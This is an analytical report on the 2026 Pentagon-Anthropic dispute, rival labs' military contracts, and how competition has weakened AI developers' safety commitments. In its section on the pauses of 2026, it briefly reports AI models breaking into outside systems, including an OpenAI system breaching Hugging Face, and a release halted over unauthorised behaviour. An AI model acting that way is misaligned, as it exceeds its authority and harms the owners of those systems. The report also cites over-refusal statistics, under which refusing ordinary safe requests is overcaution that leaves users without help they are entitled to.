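OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It keeps full discretion over its filters, supplies the model only through the cloud, and involves security-cleared engineers and safety researchers in the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But according to the California court record, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two disputed limits on military users. Google gave up some of the control that OpenAI kept, because it must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks.

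Supplying a model only through the cloud makes some weapons harder to build. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the device, which its contract does not cover. This argument is persuasive for a missile that may lose its connection in flight, but less so for the laser that Michael imagined guarding a base while soldiers slept, because that laser could stay connected to a server.

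Filters work best when a request reveals the forbidden use. A classifier can probably recognise an attempt to trace hundreds of phones, but is much less able to tell whether the phones belong to Americans, or whether department policy requires a human to approve a strike, because prompts usually omit those facts. OpenAI's filters are therefore better suited to enforcing its surveillance amendment than its weapons clause. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the negotiations who called infrastructure and later oversight "the whole game", and doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use.

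OpenAI's technical control also weakens part of the government's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, though the company had no means of doing so once the department was running the model. Yet the department accepted OpenAI, which runs and updates live filters from its own servers. If the main danger were a supplier's ability to block an operation, OpenAI's arrangement would seem at least as risky. The department could reply that a company that has accepted all lawful uses is less likely to block one. This reply fits the D.C. Circuit's finding that the department acted because of the term Anthropic refused.

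### How quickly the department replaced Claude

Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed. Officials and other people involved gave these accounts of the move:

| Date in 2026 | Account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | It would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products | Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer |
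| 15 June | At least two-thirds of AI workflows had moved | The department |
| 10 September | About 90% of classified work had moved, and Maven had moved "months ago" | Michael |
| Late September | Claude was still in use for intelligence and for operations against Iran | People who spoke to the BBC |
| 5 October | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | A department official |

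Stanley's estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The June figure comes from a department post that Roytburg reports. Vincent quotes Michael in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries the BBC's account.

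The percentages are hard to compare. The June figure counts "workflows" and Michael's covers classified work, and the department has not explained how it measured either. A workflow could be a clerk's summarising tool or a system that helps choose bombing targets. If the department moved the easy ones first, two-thirds of the workflows could have been much less than two-thirds of the important work. The department also published the two-thirds figure on X three days after the export order against Anthropic, when it had an obvious reason to advertise its independence from the company.

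Claude was hardest to replace in Maven, the platform that Palantir runs. The US military used Maven to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report carried by The News International (*Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If that is roughly right, the department could hardly have switched Claude off in March and waited for a replacement.

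Sankar also says that the replacement caused no disruption. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports him saying that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nemotron. But he sells the platform and benefits if customers believe they can change models easily. The BBC's sources say that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in wide use in late September, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had switched models months earlier. Palantir may have changed the main system while some units or tools kept using Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such models "are not just plug and play".

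There is little evidence on the quality of the replacements. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and users may have been comparing new rival models with an older Claude. A former senior official told the BBC there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of agents and email integration, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

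Most importantly, these figures measure the replacement of a supplier. Anthropic had been willing to do the work that moved from Claude to its rivals, such as sorting intelligence in Maven. There is no public evidence that a rival has run a fully autonomous weapon or a mass surveillance programme for the department, and officials said in March that the department did neither. Anthropic has lost the customer, but it is unknown whether its refusal prevented the uses it objected to, delayed them or only shifted them to other suppliers. If the department wanted one of those uses now, OpenAI's amendment would rule out much of the surveillance, and the department would probably turn to a supplier with looser terms or to an open-weight model.

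### The bargaining power of a supplier that is hard to replace

In February 2026, Claude was the only major commercial model in use on the department's classified systems. This gave Anthropic time, as officials kept using Claude for about seven months after calling the company a security risk. But the department still would not accept both of the limits Anthropic wanted in the contract.

Part of the reason is that Anthropic could have used this advantage only by threatening to withdraw Claude during a war. Wei and Shu (2026) point out in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the possibility of withdrawal alone changes a supplier's bargaining power, especially when a customer has built its work around one model. But a threat would have confirmed the government's fear that Anthropic might interfere with operations. Anthropic instead offered to keep supplying models at nominal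 cost.

A customer that depends on one supplier also has a reason to end that dependence. Wei and Shu recommend that militaries keep control of routing, records and approval in their own systems and treat each model as replaceable. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the design, but the department is moving in a similar direction. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer can change every month. Once several models run side by side in Maven, dropping one should be easier than dropping Claude was, so the next company to refuse will probably have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

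Claude was hard to remove from Maven because people had built systems around it, but engineers could eventually redo that work. Mythos gave Anthropic a different kind of advantage because it could find software flaws that other models missed, so the government would lose that ability if it switched to a rival's model. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the controversy. In late April, Axios reported efforts to give the rest of the government access to Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that around the same time, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, apparently because it worried about the model's cyber capabilities reaching the wrong people.

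OpenAI's March terms may have helped Anthropic, because they kept OpenAI's services from the National Security Agency, which was deploying Mythos in the spring. But there is no sign that the government accepted Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, in exchange for access. Cyber defence requires neither, so officials could use Mythos without settling the dispute. A distinctive model gives its developer more influence over a disputed use when the government needs the model for that use.

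The advantage may also be brief. By July OpenAI had opened its own cyber defence programme to partners in Australia, Japan, several European countries and elsewhere. If a rival can match a special capability within months, a developer has only those months to use it to negotiate lasting contract terms.

### How rivals treated Anthropic

OpenAI publicly defended Anthropic while taking over some of its work. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked officials to offer OpenAI's terms to every laboratory and try to resolve the dispute. The podcast SmarterX lists one headline about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supporting Anthropic and another about him telling staff that OpenAI was negotiating with the government. OpenAI also advertised its agreement as having more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's.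 That claim helped OpenAI promote the deal to its staff and the public, to Anthropic's detriment.

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic more directly, in open letters and in court. After Google signed its looser contract in April, a spokesperson said the company still shared the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios.

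An article reposted by the AI Incident Database describes a widespread belief that OpenAI must have offered the Pentagon something that Anthropic would not. The timing and terms of OpenAI's deal support this belief. OpenAI agreed to the deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, accepted the all-lawful-purposes term, and made its weapons limit depend on the Pentagon's own policy. Whatever OpenAI intended, having a second strong supplier made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic.

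OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute and had found a better way to protect the same limits. Its surveillance amendment is good evidence for this. Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, but the department still accepted a restriction that seems to go beyond the law. Two days later Michael told Amodei that he thought they were very close to agreement, so the amendment may even have shown that a compromise was possible. OpenAI's refusal would not have left the department without a supplier, because xAI had already signed.

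The evidence supports a different answer for each limit. OpenAI won surveillance terms close to Anthropic's, and the charge of undercutting looks weak there. On autonomous weapons, it accepted wording that gave up most of what Anthropic was defending, and it relies on its cloud deployment and filters to make up the difference. Those protections are real, but the two companies could later agree to deploy models on devices, and Warren has asked in a letter whether OpenAI's terms had already changed by May. The drafts that the department sent each company in February would show whether OpenAI negotiated better surveillance terms or the department offered it terms it had withheld from Anthropic. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

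Google's deal is stronger evidence that competition weakened the limits. It came two months after the penalties against Anthropic, when the department already had OpenAI and xAI under contract and had less need to make concessions. Google got weaker wording than OpenAI did and less control over its filters. Fortune notes that Google could argue in its defense that its rivals had accepted similar terms and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. The penalties may have persuaded Google to settle for less, or its managers may have wanted the work and cared less than OpenAI's about keeping control.

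## How competition affects safety commitments when no government is asking

OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, before the Department of War threatened any AI developer. Those rules were safety commitments, meaning public promises about how a developer will build, test, release or restrict its models. If competition alone leads companies to weaken such promises, they have less to defend when a government makes a demand.

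### Bans on military use, 2024–2025

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example | Clearer rules, and room to discuss national security work |
| Meta, 4 November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors | American security and leadership over China |
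| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons mainly meant to injure people; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned applications; human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition for AI leadership, which democracies should win |

OpenAI removed its ban on military uses without announcing it, during a wider rewrite of the policy, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). An army clerk who used ChatGPT to process an order for boots would probably have broken the old rules but would not break the new ones. Verdict reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, it had been unclear whether the ban on "military" uses allowed work such as the cybersecurity tools OpenAI was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

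That explains why OpenAI wanted an exception for cyber defence, but not why it removed the whole ban. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that the new policy put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in the narrow sense. Her reading fits what OpenAI later agreed to do on classified networks.

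Meta publishes Llama's weights, so it cannot cut off a user who ignores the licence. Three days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. The ban on military use was stopping American defence contractors, who obey licences, but not the Chinese military. Meta could reasonably conclude that the ban did little good, whatever its competitors were doing.

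Google's reason sounds most like competition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". But they meant competition between countries, not the risk of losing customers to OpenAI. Google also had commercial reasons. By then OpenAI was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and Anthropic was supplying Claude to defence agencies through Palantir. Politics had also changed, since President Trump had taken office two weeks earlier and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety.

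A developer with no rivals would still want the Pentagon's money, and would have the same reason to drop a rule that prevented the sale. Rivals add to the pressure only if the company fears that they will take the work, or that it will look unpatriotic beside them. Three changes in 13 months are too few to separate these motives, especially since the companies were watching the same customer and the same elections. The changes also have not all gone in the same direction. OpenAI's public policy now explicitly covers conventional weapons, which its 2024 wording did not mention.

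### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some safety commitments now explicitly mention competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. Under the original framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI replaced that limit in April 2025 and added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

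Suppose a rival releases a model that can help make biological weapons, and an amateur can get around its filters in an hour. Getting around OpenAI's filters takes 100 hours. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company could lower its own standard, say to ten hours, once it had rigorously confirmed what the rival had done. It would have to:

- judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
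- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The provision applies the "someone else will do it" argument to safeguards, and that argument depends on how good the rival's model is. If OpenAI's model is much better at biology than the rival's, the amateur gains something from the 90 hours saved, and OpenAI should not pass its own first test.

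The third condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's, but not necessarily by much. If every careful developer adopted the same provision, the least careful one would set the level for all of them. The critics Fortune quoted included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. OpenAI would have to announce any reduction it made under the provision, and it has not publicly announced one.

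Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not meet those requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the pause also covered deployment.

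Version 3.0 no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

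Invented figures can show how much Anthropic would have to reduce other developers' risk for continuing to be as safe as pausing. Suppose three developers without adequate safeguards, including Anthropic, each create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from about 3% to 2%. If it continues, its research and example must halve the risk from the other two to reach the same total. If it continues with partial safeguards that cut its own share to 0.2%, it needs to reduce the others' risk by only 10%.

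Nobody has measured how much one developer's safety research reduces the risk from another. The effect could be negative, because a strong competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to the frontier itself.

An appendix to version 3.0 replaces the old pledge with promises that depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

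| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| Rivals are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |
| It cannot tell which applies | To use its best judgment |

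OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it has confirmed that a rival's are weaker, while Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Because developers know little about one another's internal safeguards, OpenAI's default in practice is to keep its own, and Anthropic's is not to delay.

The older pledge was less absolute than Anthropic's account implies. From October 2024, the policy had let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and have outsiders review some of these reports. Anthropic also promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. By July, it had revised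 the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

Competition was one reason for the change, by Anthropic's own account. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on what it had learned from two years of using the policy. It had also found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considers the competition explanation oversimplified but not wrong, and reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

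A board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The comparison supports the critics more than the company, because Odysseus needed the ropes only when he wanted to escape, and a promise to pause likewise matters only when a company has a strong incentive to continue.

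### The week of the Pentagon deadline

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but no public evidence links the two. The policy concerns catastrophic risks from the models themselves, and Anthropic wrote in the new version that its usage policy covered other concerns. Hegseth's demand was about contract terms, so giving up the pause pledge would not have satisfied him.

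Version 3.0 is also unlikely to have been a direct response because it took preparation. Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting a separate trust, and the new version came with a safety roadmap and a risk report that no one could have written that day. The company was already negotiating with the department and could have had those talks in mind, but a weaker pause pledge would have been an odd concession to offer.

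An indirect connection is more plausible. Anthropic said the lack of regulation made unilateral pledges harder to keep, and the administration that opposed regulation also demanded that companies permit all lawful uses. The same political climate may therefore have contributed to both events without either causing the other.

### Pressure from private customers

A private customer can leave a developer without explanation, though it cannot declare the developer a security risk. Many complaints are about models refusing requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues gave models 250 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Anthropic conceded in March 2024 that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, and it advertised Claude 3 as much less likely to do so.

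Competition probably did some good here, because refusing to help someone stop a program protects nobody. A falling refusal rate indicates weaker safeguards only if the model also starts answering actually dangerous requests, so Röttger and colleagues included 200 unsafe prompts for comparison.

Specialists pose a harder problem because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may need the same answer about a virus. If a drug company paying $20 million a year complains that filters block its scientists, the developer can loosen the filters for everyone, lose the contract, or check who the scientists are and exempt them.

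Developers have increasingly chosen to vet such customers. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to allow it to serve sufficiently trusted users with access controls and monitoring, instead of the intensive testing it required for general release. Version 3.0 of the policy lists filter exemptions for trusted users among its protections, and OpenAI's framework counts "trust-based access" as a safeguard.

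A developer can satisfy a valuable customer by vetting it and exempting it from a limit that still applies to everyone else. Anthropic's exceptions for selected government bodies work in much the same way. But every exemption creates another account that a criminal could steal, and a sales team will want to approve the largest buyers. Developers could show whether money influences the checks by publishing how many applicants they reject and how large those applicants are.

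Companies have sometimes given up substantial revenue to keep a limit. In September 2025 Anthropic barred firms more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China, even if the firms operate elsewhere. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. At $300 million a year, the loss would be about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and twice what Ramasamy expected the company to lose in direct business with the Department of War.

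The figure comes from Anthropic. The ban also served the company's interests, because it made it harder for Chinese rivals to train models on Claude's answers and fitted the export controls that Amodei supports. It is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for something it cares about, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a limit that helped its competitors. Amodei has since claimed more broadly that Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

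### Whether developers keep their commitments

The most systematic evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

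A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but keep quiet about it, since details could help a thief. The study scored the companies at one point in time, so it cannot show whether competition lowered their scores. OpenAI scored highest despite facing some of the fiercest competition, which does not fit a simple pattern of companies keeping fewer promises when they face more competition. But large companies also have more staff to write disclosures and more journalists checking on them.

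A second set of promises is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and shortly afterwards, 20 companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 had published such policies by March 2025.

A published policy is weak evidence that the company will follow it, and the company can rewrite it. A researcher who scored Anthropic against version 3.0 of its policy could give it full marks, even though that version dropped the strictest promise. A better study would start from each company's original wording and record every change. Anthropic's changelog makes this possible for its own policy. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before building models that needed the current one. On 14 May it removed sophisticated insiders from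 the threats its security standard had to withstand, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that standard.

Anthropic explained the May change by arguing that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model. The argument is sensible, but the timing suggests that a launch date may also have mattered. The changelog alone doesn't show whether the argument or the deadline came first.

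Competition can also weaken a promise without any change in its wording, because staff and computing power spent on safety are not available for products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised share. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Faster reviews could reflect better automated tests, which OpenAI says it has built, but they could also reflect a hurry to release models before its rivals.

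### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against a steady race to the bottom is that both leading developers deliberately held back work in the second half of 2026.

| Date | What the company held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and a breach by OpenAI's models |
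| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| 28 September | OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic delayed initial training of its next model until at least January | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's restraint came after it said in July that one of its own systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then concluded it could not rule out that Astra, a separate model, had reached the critical level. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little human guidance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier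 RL Training* reports that OpenAI described its new measures as a wider tightening of standards, not solely a reaction to the breach.

The restraint included new monitoring, which adds about 20% in computing overhead according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the critical level and described the stronger safeguards it needed. The company still launched Astra that month.

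Halting GPT-6.1 Astra was more costly, because OpenAI gave up a planned release with no replacement ready. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The decision may still have made commercial sense, since a model that exceeds its authority on a customer's systems could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

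Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic gave up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have in 12 weeks in late 2025.

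Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45. Investors may have cared more about something else in the news, but a rise that large would be surprising if they had expected Anthropic to lose the market to OpenAI because of the delay.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in the same essay he proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and that he presented Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) ridicules the 14-day wait. He imagines six more generations of Claude between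 the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

Anthropic was willing to wait 14 days on its own and up to 90 days if everyone had to. The difference roughly indicates how much competition limits the company, although Amodei may also have wanted to try a short period before recommending a longer one.

Both companies asked for common rules, largely for this reason. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. The same month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

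On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a starting point for shared standards. A developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its models before making them more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind competitors.

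These appeals support the view that competition is a real constraint, because they come from companies that had just been hurt by acting alone. They also suit the companies' interests, because rules that bind every developer would slow the rivals that are catching up, so a leader could slow down without losing its lead. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers and exempt smaller ones, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

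### Competition and other causes

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, but in November it delayed its next model. Developers were competing at least as hard in November, so the intensity of competition cannot explain both decisions. The main difference was probably the company's view of the risk. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and by then several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems.

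This also shows that a change in a published policy is imperfect evidence of what a company will do. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to delay only in certain circumstances, but it delayed without announcing that any of them applied. OpenAI's written policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival was careless, but OpenAI tightened them. Policy changes still affect what outsiders can hold a company to.

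Companies can also loosen commitments because they change their minds about which safeguards are needed. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its framework because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations instead. Anthropic has said that it moved from testing every three months to every six because constant testing crowded out more thorough work. Either company may have been right. But it is easier to believe that a safeguard is unnecessary when it is burdensome, and competition adds to the burden.

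The law may also have encouraged weaker promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, since breaking a promise used to bring only some embarrassment. This is probably not the main explanation for version 3.0, because Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) also separated the two in May, when it published a governance framework for legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

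Competition explains version 3.0 better than it explains the other changes, since Anthropic gave that reason and its new duties refer to its rivals' conduct. The stated reason still deserves some caution, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting to wanting the revenue, and a developer that had come to doubt its own pledge might give the same explanation. Drafts and board papers from before February would show whether Anthropic's staff first objected to the pledge because of competitors or because they could not define the safeguards it required.

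Anthropic's next decision will be a better test than its last. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. If a rival has released a stronger model by then, waiting longer will put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage than the first six weeks did, and its policy will require it to wait only if every close rival also has strong safeguards.

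## Earlier refusals by technology companies

Technology companies refused governments long before Anthropic did. Eight earlier cases are publicly documented well enough to compare, though not all of them concerned usage limits. Some companies resisted a legal order, and others stopped selling a product even though no government had demanded new terms.

| Case | Demand | What the company refused | Penalty beyond the deal | Effect on revenue | Did a rival take the work? |
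|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | To join a secret surveillance programme | To take part | Disputed | Alleged loss of a $200 million contract | No; rivals held only their own customers' data |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | User data, without individual warrants | To hand it over, until threatened with fines | None known | None known | No; only Yahoo held the data |
| Google in China, 2010 | To censor search results | To continue censoring | None known; officials threatened the site's licence | Unpublished | Yes, Baidu |
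| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Software to help unlock an iPhone | To write it | None known | None known | Yes, an outside party |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Further AI analysis of drone footage | To renew the contract | None known | Lost the renewal | Yes, Palantir |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | Ordinary police purchases | To sell to police | None known | Lost sales, amount unpublished | Yes, smaller firms |
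| Microsoft and Israel, 2025 | Continued service to a military unit | Some cloud and AI services | None known | Lost sales, amount unpublished | Reportedly planned |
| Apple and the UK, 2025 | Access to encrypted iCloud data | To build the access | None known | None known | No; only Apple could provide it |

"None known" means only that nothing has become public.

### Qwest and the National Security Agency

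Qwest, a Denver phone company, is the closest precedent for the claim that the US government used its purchasing to punish a refusal. On 27 February 2001 its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, went to a meeting with the National Security Agency (NSA) expecting to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, Nacchio later said that the agency asked Qwest to join a programme that Qwest's top lawyer considered illegal, and that the government withdrew a $200 million contract after Qwest refused.

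Nacchio made this allegation while defending himself against a charge of insider trading. In April 2007 a jury convicted him for selling Qwest shares in early 2001, shortly before the price fell. He wanted to show that he had been optimistic at the time because he expected secret government work. The trial judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant, and the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2008) agreed. The appeals court held that an executive who knows undisclosed bad news may not trade on it, even if he also knows undisclosed good news. No court therefore decided whether the NSA had retaliated.

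Prosecutors said the allegation was false, and papers unsealed in October 2007 gave them some support. NSA's *National Security Agency Outsources Areas of Non-Mission Information Technology* (2001) announced that an alliance led by Computer Sciences Corporation had won Groundbreaker, and the unsealed papers showed that Qwest belonged to that alliance. Fierce Telecom's *Nacchio contract claim contradicted* describes Qwest as a subcontractor on a $2 billion deal and notes that nobody had revealed how much it earned. Qwest may not have earned much, since *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, describes it as one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors".

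The best evidence for Nacchio's account is a government memorandum summarising interviews with the agency's lawyers. According to a defence filing quoted in emptywheel's *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*, the memorandum stated that Qwest was denied any agency work "as a direct result of Mr. Nacchio's refusal". The filing says the government disavowed that statement after the defence pointed it out to the court. The memorandum is not public. The disavowed statement is still some evidence, but it cannot be literally true if Qwest was on the winning team.

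The government's account was also inconsistent. By April 2007 it was arguing that Qwest had never been in line for substantial business, which seems to conflict with its evidence that Qwest had joined the winning alliance. The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", while an unnamed official told the *New York Times* that Qwest had misunderstood a request aimed only at foreigners. As emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* points out, the official seemed to concede that the agency had asked for something.

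Qwest therefore had some part in Groundbreaker, but it may have received a smaller share than it expected, or lost other secret work. Losing work would not prove retaliation, because a large phone company could miss out for ordinary reasons. eWeek's *Computer Sciences Snags NSA Contract* reports that a team led by AT&T lost the main competition. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the alliance's plans for Qwest before the February meeting with what Qwest received.

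Officials seem to have used the threat of losing future contracts as leverage, whether or not they carried it out. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA sought phone companies' call records for a database. Truthdig quotes a *USA Today* report that agency representatives told Qwest it was the only large phone company holding out, and suggested that its delay might affect its chances of getting classified work.

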